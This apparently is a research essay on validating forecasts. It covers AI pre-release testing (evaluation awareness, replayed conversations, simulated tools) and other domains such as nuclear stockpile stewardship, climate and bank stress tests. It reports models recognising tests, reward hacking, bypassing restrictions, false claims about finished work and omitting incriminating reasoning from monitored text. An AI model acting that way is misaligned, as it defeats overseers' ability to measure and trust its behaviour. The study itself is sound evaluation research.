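Williams and colleagues also tested whether replayed conversations look like tests. They collected GPT-5.2's answers in real conversations, simulated ones and conventional tests. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 then classified each transcript as a test or real use. Other monitors checked GPT-5.2's written reasoning for signs that it suspected a test of its conduct, or was thinking about how someone would grade or monitor it.

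| | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions a test of its conduct | Reasoning about grading or monitoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for secretly working against the developer | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for exploiting flaws in scoring | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Tests of ability in coding, mathematics and research | 98.9–100% | 0% | 0.8–29% |

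The detector mostly relied on obvious cues, such as an exam-style question or an instruction to save the answer in a file called solution.py. Most of its false alarms on real conversations occurred when someone was trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork. A model may also recognise a published test from its training data. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) lists this as one of the routes to evaluation awareness.

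The match between real and simulated conversations is good evidence that replaying removes these cues. But in this experiment GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. Before a release, the new model continues conversations in which an older model wrote the answers, and it might detect that they are not its own.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) examined this possibility with six models from three companies. Each model rated how much coding conversations with each of the six looked like tests. All the judges rated conversations with one Claude model as most like real use, and which model had written the answers explained 11% of the variation in ratings. This effect remained when the judge could rewrite up to the last nine messages. It is probably smaller when OpenAI replays conversations with its own previous model, since the two models' styles should be closer.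 A model may also notice another model's style without concluding that it is being tested.

### Evidence from outside OpenAI

Li and colleagues at the research programme LASR Labs and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They used 746 transcripts and scored each model by the chance that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation. Guessing scores 0.5, and telling them apart perfectly scores 1. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three companies scored highest in its family. A similar 2025 study by Joe Needham and colleagues found scores of up to 0.83.

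These scores depend on the questions the researchers ask. Li and colleagues found that a fixed set of questions could understate a model's score by up to 0.08, so they chose the best questions for each model. They could not rule out that a model recognises a test and answers wrongly to hide that it has done so.

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity don't have to ask the model whether it thinks it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier, given only this activity, could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models studied. A model can therefore represent the distinction internally without mentioning it. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which altering the activity linked to this distinction changed how models behaved on safety tests, which suggests that awareness of being tested can affect the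 results.

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tried to build a more realistic test of whether models would sabotage safety research at an AI company. They couldn't safely test this at a real company, so they started from Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model plays the users and software that another model deals with. Because Petri's scenes were often unrealistic, with suspiciously convenient tools, they copied the instructions, tools and working patterns of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

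To check how realistic the simulation was, the researchers used it to rerun ordinary tasks from their own institute's use of Claude Code. They showed models pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated, and asked which came from a test. The best model was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. But when the simulated task included an opportunity for sabotage, all the models tested judged it more test-like than real use.

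Souly and colleagues distinguish two reasons a model may suspect it is being tested. The environment may be unrealistic, which better simulation can fix. The task itself may also be suspicious, because models are rarely in a position to sabotage safety research. If models later do safety research regularly, the same task should make them equally suspicious in real use, so the test would still be representative. If they don't, a more realistic environment won't help.

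None of the four models the researchers tested committed sabotage. But while reasoning about the scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility that it was being tested in 36% of cases, and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17%. The researchers accept that they could have missed a model that would sabotage the work only when it was confident that nobody would catch it.

Evaluation awareness has already led outside testers to discount their own results. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* mentions a tester that declined to give an assessment of a leading model because the model talked so often about being tested. According to the news site Transformer, Apollo Research found higher evaluation awareness in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and said that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

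### Simulated tools

A chatbot's answer is only text, but a coding agent may run hundreds of commands in a session, and their results depend on files and websites that have usually changed by the time the developer replays the session with an unreleased model. Letting that model run its commands on live systems would also risk causing the harm the developer wants to forecast.

Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to simulate the tools. They replayed about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had worked with its coding agent, Codex. When the new model issues a command, the simulator writes a plausible result, with four kinds of help:

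- the original session, so that the same command gets the same result
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which many commands can run for real without affecting anything else
- a searchable collection of past commands and their results
- access to network services that lets it read but not change anything

In the realism test, a judge read the beginning of a session with two endings, one real and one simulated, and chose the one it thought was real. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time with a basic simulator and 49.5% of the time with all four kinds of help, which is about what guessing would produce. The judge and the simulator were both GPT-5.4, so a different judge might notice flaws that GPT-5.4 misses.

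A more direct check compares how often the model misbehaves in simulation and in reality. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own sessions with simulated tools, it misbehaved at rates similar to those in the real sessions. The method also forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

The record of the original session helps the simulation most when the new model does roughly what the old one did. If the old model read a log file and the new one deletes it, the record doesn't show what would have happened next. The simulation is therefore likely to be less reliable in the sessions where the new model behaves most differently, which are the ones a developer most wants to examine.

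OpenAI has continued to apply the method to agents. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that many of the company's observations about GPT-5.6 Sol came from deployment simulation. The model more often went beyond what the user intended, such as by getting around restrictions, although the absolute rates were low.

### Tests with public conversations

Because outside testers do not have OpenAI's conversations, Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Volunteers had shared these chats in exchange for free access to older ChatGPT models. The researchers replayed 100,000 of the conversations with each of three GPT-5 models.

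Predictions made from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those made from recent private conversations. WildChat predictions of which of two models would misbehave more were right 64% of the time. Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error on dishonest behaviour from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though that difference could be due to chance.

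Public conversations with older models can reveal a fault that first appears in a newer one. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking about as often on WildChat prompts as in real use, although none of the volunteers who contributed the conversations had used a model with that fault.

WildChat works much less well for the kinds of misbehaviour most connected with agents, such as false claims about tools or finished work. About two thirds of the conversations in Sheahan and Carroll's sample had at most two user messages, so they are little like long working sessions. In the post, the errors for these six kinds are about 37 times those for the others. But the average error is only 3.6 for a group of eight kinds that includes all six, so either a few extreme cases account for much of the 37-fold difference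 or the post is using a different kind of average.

The public data also allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and asked an OpenAI model to flag any misbehaviour. For the 11 models that also had published Petri scores, the WildChat results gave almost the same ranking as Petri (a Spearman correlation of 0.97). This is surprising, because Petri's scenarios target rare and serious misconduct, while WildChat is mostly everyday chat. Sheahan and Carroll suggest two explanations, but don't know which is right. WildChat may pick up a general tendency that extends to serious cases, or common faults such as poor refusals may largely determine Petri's overall scores too.

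### What a replay can miss

Every rate in these studies, before and after release, is the share of answers that a grader flagged. If the grader misses some form of deception, the forecast and the later measurement can agree and both be too low. Graders may also do worse on answers harder than the ones people have checked them on, which is the problem the GENIES benchmark addresses.

The grader relies on the model's written reasoning to identify dishonest behaviour. For example, it counts a fact as fabricated only if the reasoning indicates that the model knew it was false. A model that stopped writing down that knowledge would appear more honest. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Astra is less likely to include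 incriminating information in its reasoning. OpenAI believes that Astra is better behaved, and it may be, but some of the fall in flags could be due to this change in its written reasoning.

New abilities are a different problem, because past conversations contain no requests that use them. The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour can find only what old requests bring out. The researchers say it would have found one such misbehaviour, calculator hacking, before GPT-5.1's release. But this is their only example, and the fault was fairly common and already known to them when they ran the audit. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, accepts that some failures will appear only after release and looks for signs of them in how users react.

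A replay of ordinary conversations will usually miss rare failures too. Suppose a model does something catastrophic once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of containing a case, while a billion real conversations would contain about 100. OpenAI says its experiments could not measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest a form of importance sampling, and a developer could also extrapolate the tail as Jones and colleagues did. Neither would help with a failure that occurs only when people use an ability the old model didn't have.

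## Why such tests are harder to validate in some domains than in others

OpenAI could check its forecasts for GPT-5.4 within weeks of the model's release, and a weather forecaster can check hers the next day. An engineer who predicts that a forty-year-old nuclear warhead would still explode as designed may never learn whether she was right. She can run simulations and stress tests as the others do, but she has much less evidence that they predict reality. Five questions help to explain the difference:

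1. Does the truth arrive later, and how soon?
2. Can testers try parts of the system in reality?
3. Do the same laws hold beyond the observed range?
4. Do people or systems react to the test or the forecast?
5. How many independent cases exist?

| Domain | Truth arrives | Real tests of parts | Same laws beyond the data | Reactions | Independent cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weather forecasts | Within days | Yes | Yes | Hardly any | Thousands |
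| Robots | Within minutes, if a real test is safe | Yes | Mostly | Few | As many as the tester can pay for |
| Language models before release | Weeks after release | Partly, on old conversations | No known laws | Models may recognise a test, and users change their requests | Many conversations, few releases |
| Nuclear weapons | Perhaps never | Yes, except the nuclear explosion | Yes, but models leave out some of the physics | None | 1,030 US tests, none since 1992 |
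| Climate projections | After decades | Yes, for example clouds | Yes for basic physics, less surely for approximations | People may cut emissions | One planet and a few past climates |
| Epidemic scenarios | Within months, if the assumed conditions come about | Partly, for example vaccine protection | Partly, because behaviour changes | People avoid infection | Few waves, each in many places |
| Bank stress tests | Only if a similar crisis occurs | Yes, for example loan losses in mild recessions | No fixed laws | Banks, depositors and governments all react | A few crises |
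| Simulated societies and war games | Soon for a survey, perhaps never for a war | Partly, for example single answers | No known laws | Models may recognise the experiment | Many surveys, very few wars |

Testers can correct their mistakes more often when they learn the outcomes sooner. Over ten years, someone who forecasts the next day's temperature every day can compare about 3,650 forecasts with the outcome, while someone who projects the climate 30 years ahead can't compare any.

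Even a known outcome can be hard to interpret if people acted on the prediction. If officials close schools because a model projects 10,000 cases, and only 3,000 people fall ill, the model may have been wrong or the closures may have prevented the other cases.

A long record can also contain few independent cases. *Integrating Surveillance and Stakeholder Insights to Predict Influenza Epidemics* checks a model for Queensland, Australia, against three past epidemics. The model gave a probability above 65% each time. But with only three trials, the 95% upper bound on the share of epidemics it would miss is still 63%. The check also included only periods with an epidemic, so a model that always gave 70% would have passed.

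### Nuclear weapons without nuclear tests

The United States held its last nuclear test on 23 September 1992. Every year since the mid-1990s, the directors of its three weapons laboratories have had to state whether the weapons still work and whether a new test is necessary. They rely on simulations, experiments on components, and records of the old tests.

In October 2025, President Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. The order's meaning was unclear because that department does not test nuclear weapons, as Lewis and Stein (2025) point out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*. A senior official told senators in March 2026 that the government had not decided what a testing programme would look like, according to Reuters' *State Dept* (2026). In May, the energy secretary testified that there was still no technical need for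 explosive tests, though the president might want one for "other reasons", according to *US still has no technical need for explosive nuclear testing* by TASS, the Russian state news agency. An underground explosion in Nevada on 30 September used only chemical explosives. It was meant to improve the detection of small nuclear tests, according to NNSA (2026), the agency that runs the weapons laboratories. In October, *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar* (Türkiye Gazetesi) reported that the US government had still not said clearly whether explosive tests would resume.

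Miller (2025) argues in *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing* that nuclear tests never measured reliability the way test flights do. There were too few tests of each design to estimate a failure rate, and engineers almost never tested a weapon as the military would use it. The tests also revealed little about why a weapon worked, because few signals escape from inside an exploding device. Designers therefore already relied on simulation, component experiments and generous margins. Miller is replying to the main technical objection to relying on simulation, which is that nobody would put an aircraft into service without flying it.

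The laboratories now express those margins in numbers. A modern warhead has a first stage that must release enough energy to set off the second. Let V be the best estimate of the lowest energy the first stage will release, and T the best estimate of the minimum needed. The margin M and the uncertainty U are

M = V − T and U = U₁ + U₂

where U₁ is how far the true output could lie below V, and U₂ how far the true minimum could lie above T. Suppose V is 100 units, T is 60, and each could be wrong by 10. The margin is 40 and the uncertainty 20, so M/U is 2. Even if both errors are as bad as they can be, the first stage releases 90 units and the second needs 70.

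This works only if U includes every important source of error. *Use of the QMU Methodology*, a review by the US National Academies, warns that the simulations leave out some physical phenomena, possibly including ones that nobody has recognised as important. In the example, a missing effect that takes away 25 units would reduce the worst case to 65 units, below the 70 needed.

According to the review, having many weapons may not protect against such an error. Suppose each weapon has a 90% chance of working. If failures come from small differences in manufacture, using two weapons raises the chance that at least one works to 99%. But if the 10% is the chance that designers have misjudged a property of the material, either all the weapons work or none do, so using a second weapon leaves the chance at 90%.

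Miller accepts that the approach is valid only for designs close to those in the test record and with enough margin. In 1974, he says, he joined a team whose design went further from that record, using new concepts that the available design tools could not yet handle. The design did not perform as expected in its test. In about four months, the team built a completely new design, which worked. Without nuclear tests, the designers might not have discovered the first design's failure.

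Today's simulations reproduce the results of broad categories of old tests, often without the adjustments designers once had to make for each test. This is good evidence that the simulations have improved. But modellers know the old results in advance and, according to the National Academies, have often set adjustable values to fit chosen sets of data. Matching an old test result is therefore weaker evidence than correctly predicting a new one.

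Miller once directed one of the laboratories and helped create the programme he defends, and most of the evidence for its success is secret. But he has changed his mind since 1992, when he told Congress that the country was not ready for much tighter limits on testing. He now considers overconfidence the main risk at the laboratories and thinks a few demonstration tests could increase it, because they would probably succeed.

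### Testing the parts

When testers cannot try a whole system, they can validate it by parts, measuring its parts and combining the measurements in a simulation. Weapons scientists can measure how aged explosives burn, X-ray an imploding component that produces no nuclear explosion, and use lasers to study materials at extreme temperatures. If the simulation is wrong about any of these, they can find out which part of it to correct.

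Some failures appear only when parts work together. Suppose a hospital's backup generator supplies 500 kW in a test, and the hospital's pumps, lifts and cooling need 400 kW when running, so each part passes. During a power cut, all the motors start at once and briefly draw 900 kW, and the generator shuts down. Testing each motor alone on the generator would not reveal this. A system with 20 parts has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three to test, and a failure may involve more than three parts.

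For about five decades, starting in the 1960s, nuclear designers who compared their simulations with real nuclear tests found that energy seemed to be missing, as if the explosions broke the law of conservation of energy. Miller reports that theory, better simulations and experiments eventually solved the mystery. The designers had noticed the problem because they had results from tests of whole weapons, and they have had no new ones since 1992.

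Engineers still test the whole system where they can. *The US Is Building a New Truck for Nukes* (Lee, 2026) describes how Sandia National Laboratories used rockets to drive a full-size truck carrying mock nuclear weapons into a barrier. The engineers will use the results to build a simulation of many other crashes. They have to argue that the simulated crashes resemble the real one, but they know how the truck's parts behaved together in at least one crash.

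### The argument that nobody can validate a model of nature

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argue in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* that models of natural systems cannot be validated. Much of their concern was with models of groundwater at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the US government planned to bury nuclear waste. Engineers wanted to show that the waste would not reach people for thousands of years.

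Natural systems are open, which means a model of one always depends on conditions the modeller doesn't fully know. For example, she can measure the rock in a few boreholes but has to assume what lies between them. She may not know which assumption was wrong if the model's prediction fails, and even a successful prediction might also have come from a different model.

In a simplified groundwater model, the water level in the wells depends on the ratio between how much rain reaches the rock and how easily water flows through it. Doubling both leaves every well at the same level but makes the water move twice as fast. Two models can therefore match all the well data perfectly, while one predicts that polluted water will reach a river in 1,000 years and the other predicts 500.

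Even a model that has matched the past may fail later, because small errors can grow and conditions can change. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five studies that compared groundwater models' predictions with what happened. None of the models had predicted accurately. They conclude that observations can confirm a model to some degree but never establish that it is true or reliable.

The logical part of this argument is weaker than it seems, because it applies equally to weather models. Other models could also have produced yesterday's correct forecast, yet people have good reason to trust tomorrow's. The five failed predictions are more damaging, because they show that matching past data made these modellers overconfident.

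Engineers reply that validation never meant proving a model true. TU Delft's textbook chapter *Verification, Calibration and Validation* says a model needs only enough accuracy to answer the question it is used for. The FDA's acceptance of the UVA/Padova diabetes simulator for single-meal tests was validation in this sense. The philosopher Weisberg argues in *Validating Idealized Models* that a theory of how evidence confirms truth is a poor guide to judging models, because many are deliberately unrealistic.

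Oreskes and colleagues had anticipated this reply. If "adequate" means that a model satisfies a regulation, someone still has to show that the regulation is adequate. If modellers may also relax the standard until their model meets it, the standard is worthless. Regulators can deal with the second problem by having an independent party set the standard before the test.

It is harder to judge whether a model is fit for its intended use when that use lies outside all the data. Suppose a model is used to decide whether polluted water will stay out of a river for 10,000 years. Its fitness for that use depends on its error over 10,000 years, which nobody can measure. The National Academies found the same difficulty with simulations of nuclear weapons. They saw no clear way to estimate a simulation's accuracy for an experiment nobody has done, except by relying heavily on expert judgement, however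 many other experiments the simulation has matched.

Stating what the model will be used for still helps, because some decisions can be made correctly despite larger errors. If the model predicts that the water will take 50,000 years, it can be wrong by a factor of five and still give the right decision, so the factor-of-two uncertainty about rain and rock in the example would not matter. If it predicts 12,000 years, the same uncertainty could make the decision wrong. But if the model leaves out a crack that carries water 100 times as fast, the 50,000 years become 500, an error far larger than the margin. To defend the 50,000-year prediction, the engineer has to look for evidence about cracks, which matching more water levels would not provide.

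### Climate projections

Climate modellers can rely on physical laws more than most people who predict decades ahead. Carbon dioxide, for example, will absorb heat in 2100 as it does now. But a typical global model divides the atmosphere into blocks tens of kilometres wide, and most clouds are smaller than that. Modellers therefore have to approximate clouds with formulas adjusted to today's climate, and those formulas may not hold in a warmer one.

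Climate modellers can test a model on past climates. In 2021, Jiang Zhu and colleagues used CESM2, a leading American model, to simulate the last ice age, about 20,000 years ago. The simulated Earth was more than 11 °C colder than before industrialisation, while fossils and chemical traces suggest a difference of about 6 °C. The researchers traced the excess cooling mainly to the model's clouds and concluded that the model probably also projects too much future warming. The ice age was a useful test because its climate was very different from the conditions modellers had used to adjust the clouds. However, a model that passed this test could still be wrong about a hotter world with much less ice.

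Old projections can also be checked against what later happened. In 2019, Zeke Hausfather and colleagues did this for 17 projections of global temperature, the earliest from 1970, and found that ten matched observations. Some of the others had assumed the wrong amounts of greenhouse gas, and after the researchers corrected for that, 14 of the 17 matched. This is good evidence that climate models can project global average temperature over a few decades, but weaker evidence that they can project rainfall in one region or warming several times as large.

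Another test treats one model as the truth. Suppose a researcher has 30 climate models and a statistical method that combines them into a range for the warming by 2100. She sets one model aside and treats its simulated past as if it were the real temperature record. She then applies her method to the other 29 and checks whether the range contains the warming that the omitted model produces. If she repeats this for every model, a 90% range should contain the omitted model's warming about 27 times out of 30. If it does so only 15 times, the method is overconfident. A method that passes can still be wrong about the real Earth, because the test can't reveal an error that all 30 models share.

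Climate models are likely to share errors because research groups borrow code and approximations from one another. In 2011, Christopher Pennell and Thomas Reichler estimated that 24 of them contained about as much independent information as eight or nine unrelated models. If the models' errors have a standard deviation of 1 °C, the average of 24 independent models has a standard error of 0.20 °C, while the average of eight has a standard error of 0.35 °C. Neither figure includes errors common to all the models, which averaging leaves unchanged. The misjudged material in the nuclear example was an error of this kind.

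### Epidemic scenarios

An epidemic modeller often projects what will happen if certain conditions hold, such as 80% of people accepting a vaccine. If only 70% accept it, the projection and the outcome belong to different situations. Howerton and Lessler (2025), in *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds*, split the difference between them into two parts:

projection − outcome = (projection − what would have happened at 80%) + (what would have happened at 80% − outcome)

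The difference between a projection and the actual outcome combines the model's error with the effect of the wrong scenario. Suppose the model projected 5,000 hospital admissions at 80% vaccination, and exactly 5,000 occurred at 70%. If only 4,000 people would have needed hospital care at 80%, the projection was 1,000 too high, and it matched the outcome only because lower vaccination added 1,000 admissions.

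The largest test of such projections comes from the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, in which several teams projected cases, hospital admissions and deaths under four scenarios at a time. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub* (Howerton, Contamin et al., 2023) examined its 14 public rounds. In seven of them, an unanticipated new variant became dominant, on average 22 weeks into the projection. After removing the periods affected by these variants and the scenarios furthest from reality, the researchers could score only 31% of the combinations of scenario and week.

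In the combinations the researchers could score, the teams' combined 95% ranges contained the truth about 79% of the time, compared with about 41% for a typical single model. The combined projections were more accurate than assuming that case numbers would stay level, but they correctly identified only 24% of the periods when numbers rose, which is when hospitals most need a warning. In 43% of the comparisons, the scenarios closest to reality did not give the most accurate projections, and the researchers say some projections were right for the wrong reasons.

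This evaluation provides little information about the scenarios that did not happen, although officials may have chosen a policy because of them. Howerton and Lessler suggest two ways to estimate the error in those scenarios, both using differences between places. Researchers can rerun the model for each US state with the vaccination rate that occurred there and see how the error changes with the rate. Or they can use the states' data to estimate how many admissions there would have been at other rates, and compare the projections with those estimates. If the states' rates ranged from 50% to 80%, researchers would have to extrapolate to estimate the error at 95% with either method. The first method also requires modellers to rerun the model without using what they have learned since.

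*Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (2026) faces the same limit with a newer kind of model that uses language models to simulate how people respond to policies. The researchers wanted to compare alternative policies whose results nobody had observed, so they tested the model on the policies that governments actually introduced in autumn 2020, from 13 starting dates. It reproduced the main turning points but tended to overstate the fall in admissions at the longest horizon, four weeks. A tester should expect similar errors for the alternative policies but can't assume they would be the same size.

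Sometimes the assumed conditions don't occur at all. *The accuracy of forecasted hospital admission for respiratory tract infections in children* describes Norwegian projections made in 2021, after pandemic restrictions had disrupted the usual infections. The "business as usual" scenario projected a winter peak of 915 admissions in January. The actual peak was 1,810 in November, a month for which the scenario had projected 466. Because that winter was far from usual, the error doesn't show how well the model would predict an ordinary one.

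### Bank stress tests

In a bank stress test, regulators estimate how much each bank would lose in a hypothetical severe recession and check whether it would have enough capital left. They can test parts of this calculation, such as how many mortgages default when unemployment rises, but only against the milder recessions in their data.

Even a recession as severe as the one in a bank stress test may not show whether the test's loss estimates are accurate. In February 2020, the US Federal Reserve published a stress-test scenario in which unemployment peaked at 10%. In April, after the pandemic began, actual unemployment reached 14.7%. Bank losses still stayed low, in part because the government sent people money and many lenders let borrowers delay payments. The loss estimates assumed no such help, so the outcome neither confirmed nor refuted them.

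Several financial stress tests have missed a coming crisis. In July 2010, only seven of 91 European banks failed their supervisors' test. Ireland's two largest banks passed, but four months later Ireland needed an international rescue, mainly because of its banks. Before the American government took over the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008, their regulator's stress test had shown that they had enough capital. Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen later found that the regulator had not updated its model of mortgage defaults as lending changed, and that its scenario for house prices was too mild.

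In 2023, the problem was the choice of scenario. The Federal Reserve's main stress-test scenario had short-term interest rates falling almost to zero. In March, Silicon Valley Bank collapsed because rising rates had reduced the value of its bonds and its frightened depositors withdrew $42 billion in a day. The bank was not yet subject to the stress test, but the scenario would not have revealed its main weakness.

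Banks also adapt to the test. Suppose one investment loses 8% in the regulator's recession, and another loses 2% in that recession but 15% if interest rates rise. A bank that wants to pass will prefer the second, which will improve its results but may make it less safe. In October 2025, the Federal Reserve proposed publishing its models and scenarios for public comment. That would help outsiders find errors, but it would also help banks choose investments that do well on the test.

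The test can also improve the outcome. In 2009, American regulators found that ten of the 19 largest banks needed a total of about $75 billion in extra capital, and required them to raise it. If one of those banks then survives, nobody can tell whether it would have failed without the money.

Testing each bank separately has the same weakness as testing each motor on the hospital's generator. One bank that needs cash may be able to sell its bonds at 98% of their value. If 20 banks sell the same bonds in the same week, the price may fall to 85%, which causes losses at banks that were sound when the week began.

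### Simulated societies and war games

Researchers use language models to play the people in social experiments, elections and wars. They often validate these simulations by reproducing a known result, such as people copying the majority. But the model may have read about the original experiment. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) tests for this by showing models the instructions from published simulations and asking what the experiment is and what result to expect. In the paper's first version, GPT-4o and Qwen-3 identified the experiment 53.1% of the time. In the paper's reruns of five published simulations under stricter conditions, the reported social behaviour often did not appear.

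Reproducing a known experiment is therefore weak evidence that a simulation can predict the result of a new one. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) similarly argues that the predictions of social simulations in general often just restate existing patterns and do not generalise to the future.

Tests on new experiments have given mixed results. In 2025, Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues built "digital twins" of real Americans from their earlier answers to a long survey, and ran 19 new studies on both the people and their twins. The twins' answers were about 75% accurate, but their correlation with the people's answers was only about 0.2. Both can be true because, if nearly everyone answers 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, a twin can be close for nearly all of them without predicting who chose 5. A model given only a person's age, education and similar facts was just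 as accurate, though its answers were less well correlated with the person's.

Language models have done better at predicting average effects. In 2024, Luke Hewitt and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 American survey experiments, such as how much a message changes people's opinions. The correlation between predicted and real effects was 0.85 overall and 0.90 for the experiments that were still unpublished, whose results the model couldn't have memorized. A researcher choosing between messages for a similar survey therefore has some reason to trust such predictions. This accuracy is not evidence that the model can predict how the same people would behave in a riot or a bank run.

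Language models can behave differently from people even in a well-known game. In one such game, two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. In the original experiment, 74% of people asked for 17, 18 or 19, which requires thinking a few steps ahead about the other player. Yuan Gao and colleagues reported in 2025 that most of the language models they tried usually asked for 19 or 20. Nearly all the more advanced methods they tested also failed to reproduce the spread of human choices.

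Some simulations combine many such players, and checking the parts separately doesn't show whether the whole is accurate. According to *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025), researchers compare results from one platform, AgentSociety, with large surveys of attitudes. But simulated people could match every survey answer and still change their minds too easily when they talk to one another. A rumour that would die out in a real town might then spread through the simulated one in a day. To check for this, researchers need data on how opinions spread, as well as on what people think.

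Tests that use war games are hard to validate because researchers have very little to compare the results with. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave language models and teams of national security experts the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models made many of the same choices as the experts, but they could be more aggressive, and their behaviour depended on the instructions. In early 2026, Kenneth Payne had three language models play 21 simulated nuclear crises, and at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of them. Researchers could have human experts play the same games and measure how much the models differ from them, but they would still not know how closely experts in a game resemble leaders in a real nuclear crisis.
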